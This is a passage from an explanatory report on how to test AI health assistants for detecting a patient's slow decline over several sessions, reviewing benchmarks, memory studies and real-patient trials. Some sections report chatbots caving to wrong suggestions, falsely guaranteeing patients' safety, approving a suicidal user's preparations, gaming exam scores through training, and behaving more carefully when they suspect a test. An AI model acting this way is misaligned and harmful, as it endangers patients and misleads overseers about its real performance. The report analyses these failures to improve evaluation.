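The team also needs the false-alarm rate for the one-message version. If that is also 15%, the assistant is worse at telling the two groups apart when the facts are spread out. If the single messages had instead set off 28 false alarms rather than nine, the assistant would be equally good at telling the groups apart in both versions, under the standard model of signal detection. That model assumes that the strength of the warning signs follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups. The 20-point gap would then arise because the assistant raises the alarm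 more readily when it reads everything at once, not because it fails to follow the patient.

A sensitivity of 95% for single messages may be optimistic. Hua and colleagues cite a 2026 study that gave ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, a complete written description of each case. The product recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much care in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. A developer whose assistant performs like this on complete descriptions should fix these errors before running a longer exam, which would cost more and mostly find the same failures.

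### Whether spreading out the facts does harm

The best-known evidence that models do worse when information arrives gradually comes from outside medicine. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban et al. (2025) gave 15 models the same tasks either in one message or in pieces over several turns. Across six kinds of task, performance was an average of 39% lower when the tasks came in pieces. This was mostly because the models became less reliable, while their best performance declined only slightly. They often made assumptions in early turns, attempted a full answer too soon and then relied on it too heavily.

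Later studies suggest that the size of the loss depends on the task and the training. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) measured a 17% decline when ten models answered factual questions from memory. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the problem to models misreading what the user wants, and reduces it by using a second component to turn vague messages into explicit instructions. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li (2026) rewarded a model for holding off on answering when it lacked information, which improved results on Laban's tests from 62.6% to 75.1%. If training can reduce the loss this much, older figures are a poor guide to how a current assistant performs, so the paired test is worth running on each new version.

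In medicine, Fang and colleagues found that stronger models mostly recover. They showed each model the question first and told it to wait until it had enough information. The table gives accuracy on the largest set of cases.

| Model | All facts at once | First answer | Answer after the last turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 93.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% |
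| Med42-v2-70B, a medical model | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% |

GPT-5-mini changed a wrong answer to a right one in 20.0% of these cases and a right answer to a wrong one in only 1.7%. That is encouraging for Ruth, whose assistant has to say something on day 3 and can correct it only later, if at all. But Fang's models worked on the same question throughout, and each new fact gave them a reason to reconsider their answer. Ruth asks about stockings, then sleep, then supper, and nobody asks the assistant to go back to its first answer.

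A study of emergency triage found worse results. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models use a five-level scale to rate how urgently patients needed care. The models read increasingly long portions of 425 simulated nurse-patient conversations. Agreement with the correct level, measured by a kappa that penalises large errors more than small ones, was 0.59 to 0.70 when the models had the complete medical record. Agreement was lower at every stage of the conversations, and it hardly improved after the first four utterances, which contain the patient's main complaint.

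On 50 of the conversations, the models could choose when to answer. The best model reached a kappa of 0.295, while each of three emergency clinicians reached at least 0.887. The clinicians also waited longer before answering. Their scores show that the conversations contained enough information, although the comparison between records and conversations is imperfect because a record can include details that the conversation leaves out.

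Srirag and colleagues call the problem anchoring, which usually means clinging to a first impression, but their experiments suggest a slightly different problem, in which the models give the main complaint too much weight wherever it appears. The models rated each stage without seeing their earlier ratings, so they had no previous answer to stick to. When the team moved the main complaint to the end of the conversation, the scores fell until the complaint appeared and then returned to normal. Shuffling the whole conversation also changed the scores, so order played some part.

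That is a problem for patients like Ruth, whose stated complaint is the least informative thing she says. On day 9 she complains of poor sleep, and an assistant that judges urgency by the complaint will give advice about sleep even after hearing about the third pillow. Vatanparvar and colleagues found a similar weakness in the assistants they tested on PatientAgentBench. Triage was acceptable in 32% to 88% of conversations, depending on the model, and one model passed on safety in 94% of conversations but on triage in only 36%. The assistants commonly acted on a request before asking about symptoms, or judged each symptom by itself. These faults appeared most when the patient had come for something non-medical, such as a refill.

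On CARE-Bench's public test set, 11 models chose the right action in 59.2% of final rounds on average, when all the facts were in, but got every round right in only 22.0% of cases. Most of this gap arises because getting every round right is a stricter test, so it is weak evidence that models do worse when they follow a patient over time. The models were right in 46.5% of all rounds, and cases had about 2.2 rounds each, so if results in different rounds were independent, the models would get every round right in about a fifth of cases. The benchmark also can't show whether a model sticks to its earlier replies, because no round included them.

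Results from real conversations are even harder to interpret. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses threads of questions from actual patients, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, and every other model's score fell too. The drop may only mean that follow-up questions are harder, and only a paired design can rule that out.

A decline in quality may not be obvious from the transcripts. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), accuracy fell within the first 20 turns while automatic measures of coherence and stability rose. The models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-4 Scout, were older, but any rater who assumes a smooth conversation is a careful one could miss a similar decline.

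### Whether a record of earlier sessions helps

An assistant needs a record of day 3 to compare with day 9, unless it asks Ruth to read from her notebook. The 90-day benchmark by Li and colleagues tests how well assistants use such records. On 86% of days, the user mentions or the assistant needs a fact disclosed 1 to 25 days earlier. In about two-thirds of these tests, the user mentions the fact without repeating its value, and in the rest the assistant has to recall it unprompted.

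Li and colleagues ran five systems on the same underlying model, and an automated grader gave each day a score from 0 to 1. Their own system, HealthJev, averaged 0.668, and a system with no memory averaged 0.510. Three other memory systems scored 0.634, 0.593 and 0.502, so one did no better than the system with no memory. A good record therefore seems to help, but the score combines recall with numerical accuracy, privacy, response to critical readings and general helpfulness. Li and colleagues give no separate result for recall or for noticing that a user is getting worse. They also had no human ratings.

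One part of the benchmark checks that the assistant uses the latest value when an old one is out of date, for example the current dose on day 45 after a change on day 12. This is right for doses, but it could reward the wrong behavior for other measurements. An assistant that replaces Ruth's 78.7 kg with 81.1 kg in its memory would answer every question about her current weight correctly but lose the trend. For weights, symptoms and mood, the record has to keep the old values with their dates.

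Keeping everything also causes problems. *MedMemoryBench* reports that in its team's own health products, results became unstable and sometimes worse as stored entries piled up, many of them nearly identical. Ruth's notebook is made up of such entries. *MedCache* (2026) describes a benchmark built from hospital records, with an average of 2,125 laboratory measurements per patient, in which some questions require the system to identify a trend across visits. This would test whether an assistant can find a trend when a question requires it, but Ruth's assistant has to look for one without being asked, while answering a question about supper.

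The closest thing to a direct test of whether earlier sessions help detect decline comes from research on depression. In *LongCounsel-8*, Li, He and Wu (2026) generated 7,749 series of five counselling sessions. Before each session, they set the client's score on the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about eight symptoms that is scored from 0 to 24, with 10 as the usual cutoff for probable depression. They based the changes in score over time on real patients who had filled in a questionnaire every three months for a year. Two language models then played the counsellor and the client in each session, with the client showing the symptoms that the score required.

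Li, He and Wu ran five existing methods for estimating depression from transcripts, in nine configurations. None detected more than 30% of the rises past the cutoff on the main dataset, or more than 40% on a second dataset. The criterion was strict, because a method had to put both sessions on the correct side of the cutoff. Two-thirds of those sessions were within three points of it, which is about the methods' average error. When a client's score rose by at least five points between sessions, the methods without access to earlier sessions recognised the worsening 72% to 84% of the time.

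Two of the methods also ran with the transcripts of all earlier sessions, and did worse.

| Method | Rises past the cutoff detected | Large worsenings recognised | Large improvements recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA, current session only | 20.5% | 74.6% | 77.6% |
| AIDA with earlier sessions | 13.6% | 70.8% | 58.7% |
| LMIQ, current session only | 22.2% | 76.8% | 78.8% |
| LMIQ with earlier sessions | 11.3% | 72.7% | 67.0% |

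The earlier transcripts made the estimates more alike, so they understated real changes. Symptoms that a client had described months before seem to have kept the estimate high after she recovered, which would explain why improvements were understated most. In a test with patients like Ruth, the same effect could cause false alarms about people who have got better as well as missed declines.

These results raise a concern about memory, but they don't measure what a health assistant would do. The methods produced a number from finished transcripts and could not ask the client questions or give advice. A current assistant told to compare today's session with the first might do much better. Still, the study shows that supplying the history is not enough, and that a tester should run the case with and without it.

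### Reassurance, and noticing without acting

Patients often play down their symptoms, and an assistant may go along with them. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, gave 17 models medical questions with the answer choices presented in stages. They measured whether a model kept a correct answer, or kept declining to answer, when the next suggestion was wrong. Splitting up the choices reduced performance by an average of up to 30%, and by 65% in certain models. A wrong suggestion in an exam is only a rough stand-in for Ruth saying that she is much the same, but a model that abandons a correct answer after a mild suggestion will probably also drop a correct warning when a patient plays down her symptoms.

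The assistant, too, can offer false comfort. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 profiles of psychiatric patients and had GPT-5.2 play them in conversations of up to 20 turns with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-3. The patients began with everyday worries and gradually pressed for more. Another copy of GPT-5.2 ended the conversation as soon as the chatbot crossed a line set in the profile, such as guaranteeing that the patient would be fine, acting as a therapist or agreeing with a harmful belief.

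When the patients followed a fixed plan, the chatbots committed a violation in 87.3% of conversations, at turn 9.2 on average. When the patients adapted to each reply, the rate was about the same (88%), but the violation came at turn 4.6 on average. Promises of certainty or zero risk made up about half of the violations in both conditions, and all of the violations with patients who had panic disorder.

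Cheng and colleagues interpret this as the gradual erosion of the chatbots' limits, but their results only partly support that. A chatbot with a constant 10% chance of slipping on each turn would also slip in 88% of 20-turn conversations, at about turn 7 on average. The observed average with the fixed plan is somewhat later, so the risk probably did rise during the conversation. However, the plan also called for harder pressure in later turns, so the study can't separate the effect of a longer conversation from that of harder pressure. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) examined 810 simulated mental health conversations and likewise found that concerning behaviour increased as they went on, though in some it stayed low throughout and in others it rose and then fell.

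Both studies measure changes in the chatbot, but neither tests whether it notices changes in the patient. They are still relevant to slow decline because a guarantee given in one session can do harm in the next. If an assistant tells Ruth on day 3 that her tiredness is definitely nothing to worry about, she has less reason to mention it on day 6.

Some assistants recognise the danger and still don't act on it. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), simulated users became steadily more suicidal over 20 turns. One described concrete preparations in three consecutive messages to a companion chatbot playing a friend. The chatbot expressed general concern at other points in the conversation, which could have earned it a point on a rubric item for "shows concern". But it responded to the preparations with warmth and approval, and never gave her a crisis line or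 any other source of help.

Health assistants make a milder version of the same error. When Hua and colleagues added a short instruction to be brief, safe and clear about what to do, the most common mistake in urgent cases was to recommend professional care without saying that it was urgent. Without the instruction, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in 8 of 51 urgent rounds and recommended it needlessly in 40 of the other 218. With the instruction, these errors fell slightly, to 5 and 36. In several other models, the instruction reduced one kind of error but increased the other, so testers have to report both.

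An assistant can also fail by advising too soon. In rounds where the right response was to ask for more information, the 11 models did so only 19% of the time, and 33.5% of the time when given the instruction. This is a problem when a patient declines slowly, because the assistant can learn the facts that separate the worsening Ruth from the stable one only by asking questions.

### Patients who announce that they are worse

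An exam can span several visits without testing whether the assistant notices decline that the patient doesn't mention. In the published AMIE script for rheumatoid arthritis, the patient begins her second visit by saying that the pain is worse. The psychiatric patients in Cheng's study and the suicidal users in the companion study also describe more of their distress as the conversation goes on. An assistant could respond correctly to any of them using only the latest message. These scripts test whether it acts on decline that the patient reports, which is worth testing, but a high score is no evidence that it would detect decline that the patient hadn't reported.

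Testers can identify such scripts by giving the opening message of the due session to a fresh copy of the assistant, with no history and no chance to ask questions. If the assistant escalates more often for the worsening patient than for the matched stable one, the message alone reveals that the patient is getting worse. The two Ruths pass this check automatically because they send the same messages.

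For mental illness, an exam writer could adapt the design of *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), which gives each simulated user one of four levels of suicide risk and, separately, a low, moderate or high tendency to disclose it. Each user has a single conversation at a fixed level of risk. To test for slow decline, the writer could raise the risk from session to session while keeping disclosure low. This would also be realistic, since signs of suicide risk in the Chinese group chats collected for *SuiChat-CN* (2026) were often implicit and scattered over several messages. Models detected the risk less well without the surrounding conversation.

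The main LongCounsel-8 dataset could be used to estimate, for the first time, how much decline an assistant misses only because it receives the facts on different days. It contains 281 courses in which the client gets worse and 1,843 in which she stays stable, and each client profile appears in ten courses on average. A team could therefore look for pairs in which the same client worsens in one course and stays stable in the other. One copy of a chat assistant would read all five sessions in a single message. Another would read them one at a time, keeping its usual memory, and say after each whether the client needed more care. This comparison would leave out the assistant's own questions, and the clients would still be simulated.

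## Whether exam results carry over to real patients

An assistant that sends the scripted Ruth to a clinician on day 9 could still fail a real person with the same illness. Doctors' scores on exams with acted patients modestly predict some of what happens later in practice, but some parts of the exam predict nothing. The main studies of AI assistants with real people cover single conversations. They suggest that assistants can take a good medical history from real patients, but that members of the public often get less help from a chatbot than you would expect from its test scores.

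### What a doctor's exam score predicts

*Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) followed 3,424 physicians who took Canada's 20-case OSCE between 1993 and 1996 and went on to practise in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005, the provincial regulators had upheld 696 complaints against them, and 17% of the physicians had at least one. The table shows how much higher the complaint rate was for scores two standard deviations lower, roughly the gap between a doctor at the 84th percentile and one at the 16th. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

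| Score | All upheld complaints | Complaints about quality of care |
|---|---|---|
| OSCE: communication | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| OSCE: history and examination | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| OSCE: diagnosis and management | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Written exam: clinical decisions | 1.51 | 1.77 |

Communication had a real but small effect. Doctors with communication scores in the bottom quarter received 4.3 upheld complaints per 100 years of practice, compared with 2.5 for those in the top quarter. On average, that is one complaint every 23 years compared with one every 40, so we can tell little about any individual doctor from the score.

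The history and examination score, which came mostly from checklists, predicted nothing. Noise probably doesn't explain this, because the score was more reliable (0.66) than the communication score (0.41), which came from only three or four cases. Tamblyn and colleagues point out that the written decision questions concentrated on steps where doctors tend to make mistakes that affect patients, and they suggest choosing OSCE items the same way. Their suggestion supports making the day 9 decision a critical item in Ruth's case.

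However, patients only complain about problems they notice, and someone whose doctor missed a slow decline may never find out. We therefore can't tell from the study whether an OSCE identifies doctors who miss this kind of decline.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), AMIE interviewed patients at a Boston primary care practice up to five days before an urgent appointment. Of the 114 patients who began the study, 100 finished the chat and 98 also went to the appointment. *The Lancet* published the results in October 2026, according to Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026).

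A supervising physician watched every chat live and could stop it if the patient became distressed by the AI, asked to end it, or seemed at risk of harm. The physicians stopped none of the 100 chats, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3%. They stepped in with remarks three times, once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was in the future, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to up to six chats. If Ruth used an assistant at home, there would be no supervisor to add a missing warning.

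The study supports the exam's finding that AMIE can take a good history. Eight weeks later, three doctors read each patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%. The results also suggest that some exam items matter less in practice. The simulated rerun of the AMIE exam scored whether the assistant asked about family history, but clinicians judged it acceptable for AMIE to skip this in 43 of the 98 cases.

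AMIE's exam lead over doctors did not carry over to real patients. In blind ratings, its management plans were about as appropriate and safe as those of the clinic's own doctors and nurse practitioners, but less practical and less cost-effective. The physicians in the multi-visit exam had to type, while the clinicians in Boston could talk to the patient, perform an examination and read the medical record. Most of the Boston clinicians who answered the survey had also read AMIE's transcript. The study's design doesn't separate the effects of these advantages. The study also used a different version of AMIE, built on Gemini 2.5 without special medical training.

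Real patients rated AMIE lower than actors had in earlier studies, especially on trust. Fewer than half felt that it was honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the difference may reflect a basic limitation of acted exams. An actor can safely tell a chatbot everything in the script, but a patient who doubts that it is confidential may hold something back.

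The study provides almost no evidence about slow decline because each patient had only one chat. Clinic staff had checked beforehand that no patient needed emergency care, and none ended up needing it, so the study didn't test AMIE's ability to escalate. It excluded patients who were pregnant or had a mental health complaint. It also had no comparison group of patients who saw a doctor without talking to AMIE first, so it can't show whether AMIE improved care.

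People like Ruth were also underrepresented. More than half of the clinic's urgent visits were by people over 60, but the participants were younger and needed a laptop or desktop computer. Supervisors noticed that older patients took longer because they typed slowly and had long lists of medicines.

AMIE's internal reasoning became more certain as a conversation went on, whether or not its list of diagnoses included the right one. When the list was wrong, more turns did not improve it. This is one reason to test return visits. If the same happens between sessions, an assistant that blamed Ruth's tablets on day 3 could be even more certain of that explanation by day 9.

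### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios of someone falling ill at home. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search. The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models and repeated the experiment with a language model in place of each person.

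| | Model alone | Model with simulated user | Model with person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

People using a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and worse at naming a relevant condition. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations with people, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the team read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never added more symptoms. When a model did make a correct suggestion, many participants left it out of their answer.

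Simulated users reproduced a little over half of real users' drop in accuracy at naming conditions, but none of their drop at choosing the level of care. They were also unrealistically consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care in either all ten repeats or none.

Simulated scores were also poor predictors of which scenarios people would find hard. For the level of care, when simulated users scored ten points higher on a scenario, people scored only two to three points higher. This is partly an artefact, because the simulated scores were nearly all 0% or 100%, while people's scores probably varied less between scenarios. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two sets of scores. However, each of these estimates is based on only ten scenarios and has a wide margin of error.

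The simulator was basic. The model was given the whole scenario and told to act as the patient, without the personas or controllers that later teams added. A better simulator might behave more like real users, but its designers need to show this by comparing it with people. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) offers a general method, which extracts a scenario and a persona from real chatbot conversations, has a model act as the user, and compares the simulated conversations with the real ones.

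Bean's participants were also acting. They were paid £2.25 and were reading about someone else's headache. A frightened person with a real headache might try harder or describe it less clearly. The study used chatbots from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated it directly with current ones.

The closest later study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), used people's own symptoms. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five chat agents built on Google's Gemini. One agent let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four were set up to draw out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. The researchers compared these lists with the diagnoses users said a clinician had given them. On average, the four interviewing agents were about 28% more accurate than the user-led one. Assistants can therefore recover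 much of what people leave out by asking for it, so it makes sense for an exam to withhold facts and test whether the assistant asks for them.

### What a real patient can do differently

The scripted Ruth writes on days 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 regardless of what the assistant says. If the assistant tells her on day 6 that swollen ankles are normal at her age, it still gets another chance on day 9, but a real patient, who decides when to write, may not do so again until she is in hospital. The assistant also gets no credit for a clear warning that would have brought a real patient back on day 8. A tester could correct for this by having the simulated patient skip her next session after false reassurance and return early after a specific warning.

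Patients can also switch assistants between day 0 and day 9, or turn off memory because they don't want a company to keep their health data. Either way, the second conversation starts with no history. Running Ruth's case with one earlier session missing would show how well the assistant works with an incomplete record.

Other people can influence what the patient reports. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes an experiment in which family or friends played down the symptoms in cases given to ChatGPT Health. When they did, the odds that the recommendation changed in borderline cases were about 12 times as high, and most changes were towards less urgent care. The interval around that estimate is wide (3.7 to 36.6), but it would still be useful to add a husband to Ruth's script who says that she always worries.

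People also use chatbots for more than asking about symptoms. *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (Flashman, 2026) reports that patients use them to prepare for appointments, question their treatment and write complaints. Ruth might mention that she now sleeps in an armchair while asking for help with a letter about the nurse who never rang back. *SIM-UT* (2026) includes a similar test, where simulated users of a diabetes chatbot for Kenya mention emergency symptoms within routine questions about diet and exercise.

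A patient may ignore good advice. Suppose Assistant A catches 90% of worsening patients in the exam. In real use, 70% of such patients write again in time, and 60% of those who get the right advice follow it, so Assistant A gets 38% of worsening patients to care (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6). Assistant B catches only 80%, but it explains itself better, so 80% write again and 75% follow the advice. It gets 48% to care (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75). An exam that scores only the advice would still rank Assistant A higher.

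### Higher scores without better care

A developer who trains an assistant on an exam can raise its score in ways that don't help patients. If simulated patients answer 30 questions without complaint, the assistant may learn to ask 30, even though a real person might give up after ten. The assistant can also learn to write longer replies if the grader favours them, or to raise the alarm in whichever session most training cases get worse.

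Google's team refined the prompts for the Boston study partly on conversations with simulated patients, and AMIE still took good histories from real ones, so training on simulated patients isn't necessarily a mistake. But when the training and the test both rely on simulated patients, as in much of the ResidencyRL work, a higher score can mean better care or just a better fit to the simulation. A developer can better tell which by running each new version on three sets: the training cases, new cases from other writers with a different patient simulator, and a few cases with human actors. If the score rises only on the training cases, the improvement is specific to those cases and their simulator.

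Published cases also become less useful as tests over time. Google has released all 120 AMIE scenarios, so later models may have been trained on them and could recognise a patient from the opening message. A team that publishes its cases for scrutiny should keep a second set private.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, even if it has never seen the case before. Neat messages sent exactly three days apart, each with one medical clue, don't look much like ordinary use. If the model is more careful when it suspects a test, its score will overstate how well it does with real patients. The tester can check for this by mixing scripted conversations with real ones, used with permission, and asking the model which are which. If it can tell them apart, the scripts need more typing errors, more irrelevant questions and less regular gaps between messages.

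The form of the question can change the results considerably. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reran the earlier ChatGPT Health test on six frontier models. The models failed to send 17% to 50% of clear emergencies to the emergency department, depending on how the prompt presented the case. These rates and the original 51.6% for ChatGPT Health are all rough, because they come from only four case descriptions. With more natural wording, models tended to recommend too little care when the description was sparse and too much when it included objective findings. If that holds over several sessions, an assistant is most likely to recommend too little care for Ruth when it hasn't asked for her weight.

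### Checks outside the exam

In medicine, an unannounced standardized patient books an ordinary appointment, and the doctor doesn't know which patient is the actor. Testers could do the same with an AI product by having an actor open a normal account, keep the default settings, and write Ruth's messages in the phone app on the scheduled days. This tests the whole product, including its memory, its hidden instructions and any model update halfway through. Each patient needs a separate account, because otherwise the assistant may mix up the Ruth who is getting worse with the one who is stable. Testing 20 pairs of cases takes 40 accounts and 200 conversations, but they can all run in the same 12 days. Using the real calendar also removes any confusion about story dates.

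The ChatGPT Health study and the test of ChatGPT by Pu and colleagues partly resemble real use because both used a consumer product, but neither included a patient who returned for another session.

A second check is to replay real conversations. With patients' consent, a team collects conversations from people who later went into hospital and from similar people who stayed well. The team shows the assistant each conversation up to a given day, hides what happened next, and records the first day on which the assistant escalates. The symptoms, wording and gaps between messages are then real, but the patient was answering another assistant's questions. If the new assistant asks how many pillows she sleeps on and nobody asked at the time, the record has no answer. Replay can therefore fairly test how an assistant uses the information it is given, but not whether it asks good questions.

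The most direct check is to follow what happens to users. Brodeur and colleagues reviewed medical records after eight weeks, and Breda and colleagues surveyed users after two weeks. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues that looked at both what people intended to do after using a symptom checker and the care they actually got. Records are better than surveys for detecting slow decline. Only 9% of Breda's users reported a diagnosis from a clinician, and a user the assistant wrongly told to stay at home may have no diagnosis to report.

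A trial that measures patient outcomes needs many patients. If 10% of heart failure patients normally had an emergency admission during the trial and a good assistant reduced this to 8%, the trial would need about 3,200 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller trial could measure the time between the first warning sign in a patient's home readings and their first contact with a clinician.

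Researchers also can't simply repeat Tamblyn's study with assistants, because it relied on thousands of doctors and there are far fewer widely used assistants. They can instead compare the types of patient an assistant misses in the exam and in real use. If the simulated patients it misses mostly complain of poor sleep, the real patients it misses should too. If those real patients mostly have some other complaint, the exam is testing the wrong cases.

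Adam Mahdi, who co-led Bean's study, argued in a University of Oxford press release that AI systems need testing with real users just as new medicines need clinical trials. Bean and colleagues recommend that regulators consider such testing before deployment. What a maker must prove today depends partly on whether its product is legally a medical device. The European Union and the United States decide this largely by the product's intended purpose. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence for devices and continued monitoring after release, but it may not cover a chatbot offered only for general health information, even if people like Ruth use the chatbot to decide whether to call a doctor.
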